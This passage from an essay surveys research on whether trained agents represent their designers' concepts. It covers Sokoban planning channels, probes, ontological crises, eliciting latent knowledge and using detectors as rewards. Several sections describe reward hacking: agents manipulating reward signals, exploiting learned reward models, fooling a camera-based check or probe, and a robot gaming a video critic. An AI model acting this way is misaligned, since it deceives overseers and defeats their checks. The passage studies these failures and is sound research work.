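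A more systematic test used corridors. One box and its target lie at the far end of a corridor, and a second box stands next to a target at the entrance. Pushing the second box onto that target earns a point immediately but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but had to stand still for three steps first to do so when it was 14 squares long. We'd expect this if a route has to spread back along the corridor, square by square, before it can affect the first push.

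The researchers then changed the plan directly. In levels with a short and a long route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the long route's first move to the square where that route began. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

Edits to the agent's own path succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random directions of similar length. Edits to a box's path succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions. These edits avoid the weaknesses of the pushes on IRIS in Breakout.

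### Channels that hold the route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied another agent of the same design, trained for two billion steps. It found that individual channels hold the routes, so researchers can read them without a probe. In a "box-down" channel, for example, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box down from there.

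In a manual inspection of all 96 of the network's channels, 59 were classified as path channels. Of these, 20 hold the boxes' routes, 10 hold the agent's route, and 29 combine several directions. Some hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold later moves, which lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times.

When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the path channels' larger effect isn't just due to there being more of them.

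Editing the box channels made the agent take a chosen alternative move 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues think probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect it.

### One box, two routes

In a simplified version of one of their examples, a box is at A1 and its target is at C3 (letters are rows, numbers are columns), with no walls between them. The box can go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

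1. The network detects the box and the target. It raises the values for both "down" and "right" at A1. It also raises "down" at B3 and "right" at C2, the two squares from which one push would reach the target.
2. Kernels extend these beginnings in straight lines. Going forward from the box, "down" spreads from A1 to B1, and "right" from A1 to A2. Going backward from the target, "down" spreads from B3 to A3, and "right" from C2 to C1.
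3. Other kernels make the turns. They connect "down" at B1 to "right" at C1, and "right" at A2 to "down" at A3. Both routes are now complete. Negative values at the target keep them from running past it, and walls would stop them in the same way.
4. The directions compete at A1, where each one suppresses the other. The network's weights slightly favour "down", so "right" fades and its route disappears.
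5. The agent has to stand above the box to push it down. Its own movement channels therefore copy the box's route one square higher and add a path from the agent to the box. A last group of channels picks out the next move.

In the real example, the network settled on a route by the end of its second step, or six ticks. In a similar level, the researchers removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.

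The kernels that extend a route encode where a push will take a box. This is part of a world model, though training never directly required the agent to predict the next position.

The same kernels help the agent back out of dead ends. In a larger level, a route growing backward from the target ran into a wall, where the network produces a strong negative value. The negative value spread back along the route to the last junction, and another branch replaced the blocked one. When the researchers made the value at the wall positive, the planned route went straight through the wall. They repeated this kind of edit on cases from 512 levels. It preserved the neighbouring part of the route in 85.1% of cases in the channels for later moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for the next few moves.

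### What the explanation leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and some of their labels are imprecise. They predicted each channel's activity from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves. The predictions had an average correlation with the true activity of 0.66 for box channels and 0.48 for channels that combine directions, the latter not much higher than the 0.40 for unlabeled channels. The method was simple and probably underestimates how well the labels describe the channels, but the account of what the channels represent is clearly incomplete.

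It also doesn't explain how the agent decides to leave one box and work on another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. But the main parts recur in four other agents, which were trained separately and developed similar channels and kernels.

The agent's preferences differ slightly from the designers'. Every step reduces the reward, so a shorter route is better, but the path channels don't record length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it connects first. In one level, the researchers gave it two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, that each needed two more squares, and it chose the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a learned goal. The claim that the agent plans is well supported, but the evidence that its goal differs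 from the reward comes mostly from this artificial case.

### Why Sokoban fits so well

Sokoban makes it unusually easy for a network to learn to represent the game in its designers' terms. The input identifies every object, and the network has a position for every square. A push moves a box only to a neighbouring square, and a small kernel can represent that movement. The agent trained on 900,000 different levels, so it couldn't memorise routes, and it earned the largest reward only if every box reached a target. No simpler cue was enough to solve the levels, whereas in CoinRun an agent could succeed by running right.

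A grid layout alone isn't enough to produce the "next approach" variable. Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of network on Mini PacMan, which also takes place on a grid, and found little sign of it. Probes did better when limited to the next 16 steps, but the agent seemed to plan towards a particular pill or ghost, however far away it was. The researchers suspect both of their variables are "mere correlates" of the ones the agent uses.

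Training also affects whether a model forms a map-like representation. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small language models on paths through grids. A model trained on random walks developed such a representation, while models trained on shortest paths relied on strategies tied to the particular path.

Even in Sokoban, the agent's representation doesn't perfectly match the designer's objects. The path channels record that some box will move down from B1, but not which one. Neither study reports a variable that tracks a single box through the whole game, as a designer's list of objects would.

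Researchers also have to think of the right variables to look for. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent but not Bush and colleagues' findings. Their best system rediscovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings. It probed for similar concepts but missed the Sokoban agent's search from both ends. Other AI systems recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings, partly because they chose unsuitable variables to probe for early on. The models may have seen the original paper in training, but if so, it didn't help the weaker systems much.

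### A language model on a text grid

A language model moving through a grid is a useful contrast because its network isn't shaped like the board. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on grids written as text, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model saw the whole grid and chose one move at a time.

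The researchers used probes to predict what was on each square from the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. On 11 by 11 grids, a nonlinear probe was right 75.7% of the time and a linear one 39.1%. The nonlinear probe placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, even in the largest grids, but it often missed walls. A rough map may be all the model needs at that point, since it can look back at the grid in the prompt whenever it chooses a move.

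On average, 57.9% of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The share ranged from 37.4% in mazes to 88.4% in nearly open grids.

These figures probably overstate how many failures a wrong map caused. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often optimal, so a bad move can easily look good on an inaccurate map by chance. Comparing the moves with maps that contain random errors of the same size would show how often this happens. Across all moves, the model's moves also matched the real grid more often (87%) than the decoded map (82.5%), which is hard to explain if the model acts on the decoded map. The researchers suggest that reducing the agent and the goal to single squares discards some of the information in the map.

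After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from about 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to decode. The researchers trained another decoder to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. For longer sequences, the model's activity before reasoning was more informative, but the decoder got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, but a decoder that had learned only that moves often repeat would also do better than chance. The Sokoban probes, by contrast, recovered routes that ran to the end of the game.

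The causal evidence is also weaker. The researchers patched in activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching one layer at the tokens they had probed had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the grid's tokens or just before the model gave its move.

Edits worked better in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, which used sequence models that predict other agents' actions. For each subgoal, the researchers trained a small add-on that changes the activity in the middle of the network. They could make the model visit subgoals in new orders by switching on the add-ons in sequence. But the add-ons were themselves trained on good examples of each subgoal, so they may have contributed some of the skill.

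GPT-OSS-20B also sometimes picked up a key it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys usually matter in games.

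## What follows for goals stated in human concepts?

Designers write a game's reward in terms of coins, balls and boxes, but the agents they train often track something else. In a game, the agent loses some points because of this mismatch. It matters more when someone states a goal in human concepts and wants an agent to pursue it in situations it wasn't trained for. AI safety researchers were writing about this problem before deep networks learned to play Atari games, at first in idealised agents without neural networks.

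### When an agent replaces its model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose programmers wrote its model of the world by hand. They also gave each state in the model a utility, a number for how good that state is. The agent later adopts a more accurate model with different states, and the old utilities no longer apply to anything in it. de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then switch to a quantum model that may not mention atoms at all.

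The proposed solution is a function φ that maps each new state to an old one, so that the new state can inherit its utility:

new utility of s = U(φ(s))

If φ spreads a new state over several old ones, its utility is their weighted average.

To choose φ, de Blanc also uses a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, and looks for the pair that best lets each model stand in for the other. Translating a state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting in the new model. The two models should also predict the same observations. So φ and φ⁻¹ should minimise

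Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + the same terms with the models swapped

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ hold the probabilities of moving between states after action x in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ hold the probabilities of each observation. D is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

Here is an invented example with two old states and three new ones. Each turn, an agent either takes a coin from a bag, putting back any coin it already holds, or leaves its hand empty. A sensor reports "coin" or "empty". The programmers' model has the states "empty" and "coin", with utilities 0 and 1. The agent then learns that half the coins are fakes, which the sensor can't detect. The best φ is:

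| | New: empty | New: real coin | New: fake coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: empty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Old: coin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Inherited utility | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When φ⁻¹ splits the old "coin" equally between real and fake, every term in the formula is zero, so the translation is perfect by this criterion. It also makes a fake coin worth as much as a real one. The programmers may not want that, but their model had no fakes in it, so the structure of the two models can't show whether they do.

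de Blanc's own example is a corridor that turns out to have five places instead of four. The agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The best φ from ten runs of a simple search matched the two right-hand ends, so the goal carried over. It split the new middle place about equally between the old second and third places. Had the goal been to stand in the second place, the new second place would have had a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5, which is harder to judge. de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also needs both models as explicit lists of states, which a trained network doesn't provide.

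### Diamonds and ghosts

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses how to program an agent with unlimited computing power to make as much diamond as possible. Specifying this goal is difficult, even though diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The programmers may be wrong about what carbon is ultimately made of, or they may know exactly what it is and still be unable to find it in the agent's model. Games have only the second problem. The designers of CoinRun know exactly what a coin is, but researchers still disagree about whether the trained networks encode it.

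If the agent could consider only universes made of classical atoms, it would always have something to count, but its goal would refer to the wrong thing. Because the real universe follows quantum mechanics, the simplest explanation left to the agent would be a giant computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer.

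We would want the agent to conclude that carbon atoms are really nuclei with six protons and carry on. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and treats it as an open problem. It is difficult partly because it can involve a value judgment, such as whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. The fake coins raise the same kind of question. An agent could also run into the problem long before it discovers new physics, by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Othello-GPT's use of "mine" and "yours" instead of colours is a harmless case of this.

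John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* adds that the human concepts may themselves not refer to anything real. People mostly care about things they infer rather than sense, such as whether a stranger is happy. These things are latent variables in people's models of the world. People want the stranger to be happy, not just look happy, but "the stranger's happiness" is defined only within a model that could be wrong. For example, if someone cares about the happiness of ghosts, an AI that adopts their model will make bad predictions, while a better model will contain nothing that corresponds to ghosts.

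Abram Demski replies in the comments that what to do when a valued thing turns out not to exist should depend on the person's own preferences, not on a general rule for matching models. On this view, the AI should learn how people would want to revise their concepts. This seems right for the fake coins, where the natural solution is to ask the programmers. But Arbital points out that the agent then needs to identify the programmers in its new model, which could raise the same problem.

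Pong's designers can't be wrong about whether the game has a ball, because their program creates it, but people could be wrong about what a concept like happiness refers to. A good match between learned and intended variables in a game is therefore weaker evidence about goals such as human happiness than it might seem.

### The argument and its weak points

The worry about goals stated in human concepts comes down to three steps:

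1. Someone states a goal in terms of the designer's variables.
2. The agent's own variables may omit, merge, recode or replace these.
3. The stated goal may therefore pick out nothing inside the agent, or the wrong thing.

The first step holds for games, where the reward code refers directly to the designer's variables. For the second, there is at least some evidence of each kind of change:

| Change | Possible example | Effect on the stated goal |
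|---|---|---|
| Omitted | Engine wear, in an agent trained with PPO | Nothing to refer to |
| Merged | The coin and the end of the level in CoinRun | Fails when the two separate |
| Recoded | Disc colours in Othello-GPT | Works after translation |
| Replaced | The ball by the opponent's paddle in Pong | Refers to the wrong object |

Recoding is the best established of these changes, and omission is the hardest to show with probes. None of them is inevitable, since the Sokoban agents plan in terms of squares and pushes.

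The third step matters to someone who wants to find, check or change the goal inside the network, but it may not matter to someone who only wants the agent to behave well, because there are other ways to achieve that.

### Letting the environment keep score

An agent doesn't need a concept of a coin if the game detects when the player touches one and gives the reward. De Blanc accepts that an agent whose goal is defined by its inputs, including a reward signal, never faces an ontological crisis, because its inputs stay the same when its model changes. But de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for what the builders want, and the agent may try to manipulate it. Arbital makes a similar objection, that an agent rewarded for seeing diamonds could put pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam.

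Training an agent with a reward computed by the environment can work if the reward is right, training covers the situations that matter, and the agent doesn't tamper with the reward. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels was enough to make agents miss far fewer coins, and nobody had to find the coin in the network. This approach no longer helps if conditions change after training stops, because the reward can't correct a frozen policy. It also fails when no program can compute the reward, as with most goals outside games.

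People often train a second network to predict which behaviour humans would prefer, and use its output as the reward. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) did this for Pong. When the reward predictor was trained in advance and then left unchanged, it captured only part of the true reward, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) found that agents persistently exploited errors in a learned reward only when people stopped providing new feedback. A learned reward therefore needs regular correction, so someone must still be able to tell when the goal has been met.

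### Would capable learners find the same variables?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that capable learners tend to find the same variables. If it is true, a goal stated in human terms would usually have a counterpart inside the agent. Wentworth discusses the hypothesis in Filan's interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), and Wentworth and Lorell prove a version of it for two idealised learners in *Natural Latents* (2025).

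Both learners make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas is an example. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to determine it, and once it is known, the details of one portion give almost no information about the details of a distant portion.

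If Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent, it can be calculated from any variable Bob uses that satisfies mediation. Bob's variable must carry everything that X₁ and X₂ share, and redundancy means that Λ is something they share. Only natural latents come with this guarantee, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable. Each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's variable must be computable from either one, which is the redundancy condition.

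The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The batches are independent once the bias is known, and they nearly always agree on which side came up more often. Knowing one batch leaves, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the other. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

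The theorem about natural latents may help little with a stated goal, as Pong shows. In ordinary play, the part of the screen that shows the ball and the part that shows the opponent's paddle reveal roughly the same height, so that height is close to a natural latent of the two parts. Two learners could translate it into each other's terms, but the theorem doesn't determine whether it is the ball's height or the paddle's, and the designers' reward depends on that difference.

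The assumptions also exclude many of the agents in question, because model-free agents and MuZero don't learn to predict what they will see. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. Even where one exists, the theorem shows only that a translation exists, not that a linear probe could find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the learners would still have to work out which words refer to which variables.

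They also cite evidence that real networks converge. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as networks become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even when one network is trained on images and another on text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of this trend comes from how researchers measure similarity. Some similarity scores rise with network width even when two networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best-matching pair scores higher by chance.

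To correct for both effects, they shuffled how the inputs were paired and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. This largely removed the convergence in overall similarity, but the networks still shared many of the same nearest neighbours for each input. The overlap expected by chance is low and doesn't depend on width. With k neighbours and n inputs, it is k/(n − 1), or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs.

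*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour test was local and ignored distances, while the overall tests were global and depended on them. The paper introduces a global test that ignores distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs in each network, then counts how many links two networks share. Agreement on these links also grew with capability after the correction. Agreement weakened, both locally and globally, when the links also had to have similar lengths. So networks seem to converge much more on which things are related than on how far apart they are.

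*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical. It warns that without a stricter test of what a representation is about, researchers using the hypothesis could mistake spurious correlations for real representations, and it recommends studying how networks use their representations in tasks. The correction for chance solves only part of this problem, because networks trained on the same data can also agree by learning the same shortcut. For example, CoinRun agents that all represent the coin and the end of the level as one thing would agree with each other.

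None of these convergence tests used game-playing agents. When more than one variable works in training, even nearly identical learners may come to rely on different ones. For example, some of the maze agents found the yellow line by its red light, and others found it by its green light.

### Translating what a model knows

Perhaps the agent doesn't need to share our variables if we can translate them. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025), a theoretical paper, studies translation between two agents who are aware of different things. It proves that a consistent translation exists exactly when both agents' languages are incomplete descriptions of one joint set of possibilities. For Othello, this set could be the board together with whose turn it is. For CoinRun, it would list the coin and the wall separately. But an agent that has merged the two can't express "the coin, away from the wall", so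 it would have only an approximate translation of "get the coin".

Finding the translation is a separate problem, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain why it is hard in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI carries out the plan whose predicted footage looks best to people. But swapping the diamond for a fake could look just as good. The network presumably has some internal record of the swap, since it predicts the footage correctly. The researchers would therefore train an extra output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the network's internal activity.

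People can provide the right answers only for situations they understand. Two very different reporters would fit those answers equally well:

- The *direct translator* works out where the diamond is from the network's own variables.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage.

The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when the footage fools people. If people make any labelling mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better. The choice resembles the one between the ball and the opponent's paddle, but it is harder because nobody can reliably label the cases that would separate the two.

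Penalising complexity may fail to favour the direct translator. Simulating a person seems complicated, but the translation may become more complicated as the network's model of the world grows, while the human simulator stays the same size. Penalising computing time looks more promising, since the direct translator can reuse work that the network has already done. Christiano and colleagues describe ways this could fail too, but they can't rule out that a well-chosen dataset would make it work. They worry most about networks whose variables don't match any concept a person would recognise.

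A probe is a very simple reporter, which is a model trained to read out what another model represents. Reporters can have the human simulator problem, where they learn to predict what a person would believe instead. Probes for Atari avoid this because their labels come from the console's memory, which is correct whatever the screen shows. A probe trained on people's judgments of video would not avoid it.

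### Using a probe as the goal

If a probe for the coin works well, one could reward the agent whenever the probe detects that the agent has the coin. The probe would then have to stay accurate in whatever situations the agent reaches while trying to increase the probe's output, not just on test frames. If the probe reads the network being trained, training may also change the activity that the probe relies on. Concept bottlenecks remove the need to search for a probe direction by making the policy work from named quantities, but someone still has to choose the right quantities.

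In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model, Gemma 3 12B, had properly corrected or withdrawn a false claim. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, with web search. They then used the probes' output as a reward, which cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini directly. They report that the complete system made 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and the rest came from corrections made along the way.

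The LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability* raises the standard objection that training against a detector eventually makes the detector worse. Prasad and colleagues partly guarded against this by having their probes read a frozen copy of the original model during training, so the policy couldn't raise its reward by changing its own internal activity. It could still learn to write text that produced misleading activity in the frozen copy. In a check with one random seed, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activity after 360 training steps as on the original model's. But Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the results, so this evaluation could easily miss an error that the policy had learned to exploit.

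Other attempts have failed. In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found a linear probe that identified correct solutions to arithmetic puzzles almost perfectly, but the model's performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* used features from inside a robot's policy to choose among possible actions. The chosen actions scored much higher on those features, but the robot succeeded in one of four trials, compared with all four when it acted normally. Four trials are too few to show much.

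The clearest evidence about what goes wrong comes from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Its detector is a separate network, Robometer, rather than a probe. Robometer takes video of a robot as input and estimates whether the robot has followed an instruction. Luo, Xu and colleagues trained simulated robot arms to open the middle drawer, using either Robometer or the simulator's measure of success as the reward. The table shows changes in percentage points from a starting policy that opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of trials and opened the upper one instead in 14.1%.

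| Reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's own measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Robometer is barely better than chance at telling a success from a failure in which the robot opens the wrong drawer. Given one of each, it scores the success higher only 54% of the time. The usual test, which compares a random success with a random failure, gives 85%, because in most failures the robot hardly achieves anything and they are easy to recognise. The success rate is misleading too, since someone who checked only that would think training with Robometer had worked.

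The researchers explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximises reward r with a penalty of strength β for departing from the original policy, the share of each outcome c changes like this:

new share of c ∝ old share of c × average of e^(r/β) over c

When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over everything the policy does. The average reward was 0.64 for the right drawer, 0.61 for the wrong one and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. So the robot opens each drawer more often, and trials in which it opens neither become less common. The detector can therefore make the wrong choice more common by scoring the wrong object higher than the agent's usual failures, even if it scores the right object higher still.

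The rule needs only the original policy's behaviour, so researchers can apply it before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube that stood next to a decoy, and Luo and colleagues predicted in which of three arrangements training would go wrong. In that arrangement, training with Robometer raised the share of trials in which the robot stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%, while in the other two it eliminated the error. The drawer result also held on a real robot arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials after training with Robometer and in 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure.

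The last row of the drawer table shows their repair. After each simulated trial, they returned every object that the instruction didn't mention to its original position, redrew the video frames and scored the new frames with Robometer. With this change, opening the wrong drawer earned an average of 0.19 before training, below the 0.27 average over all trials, so the rule no longer predicted that this mistake would become more common. Redrawing the frames without moving anything back didn't help. The repair needs no human labels, but it requires a simulator that keeps a list of the objects and their positions, and an instruction that can be matched to that list.
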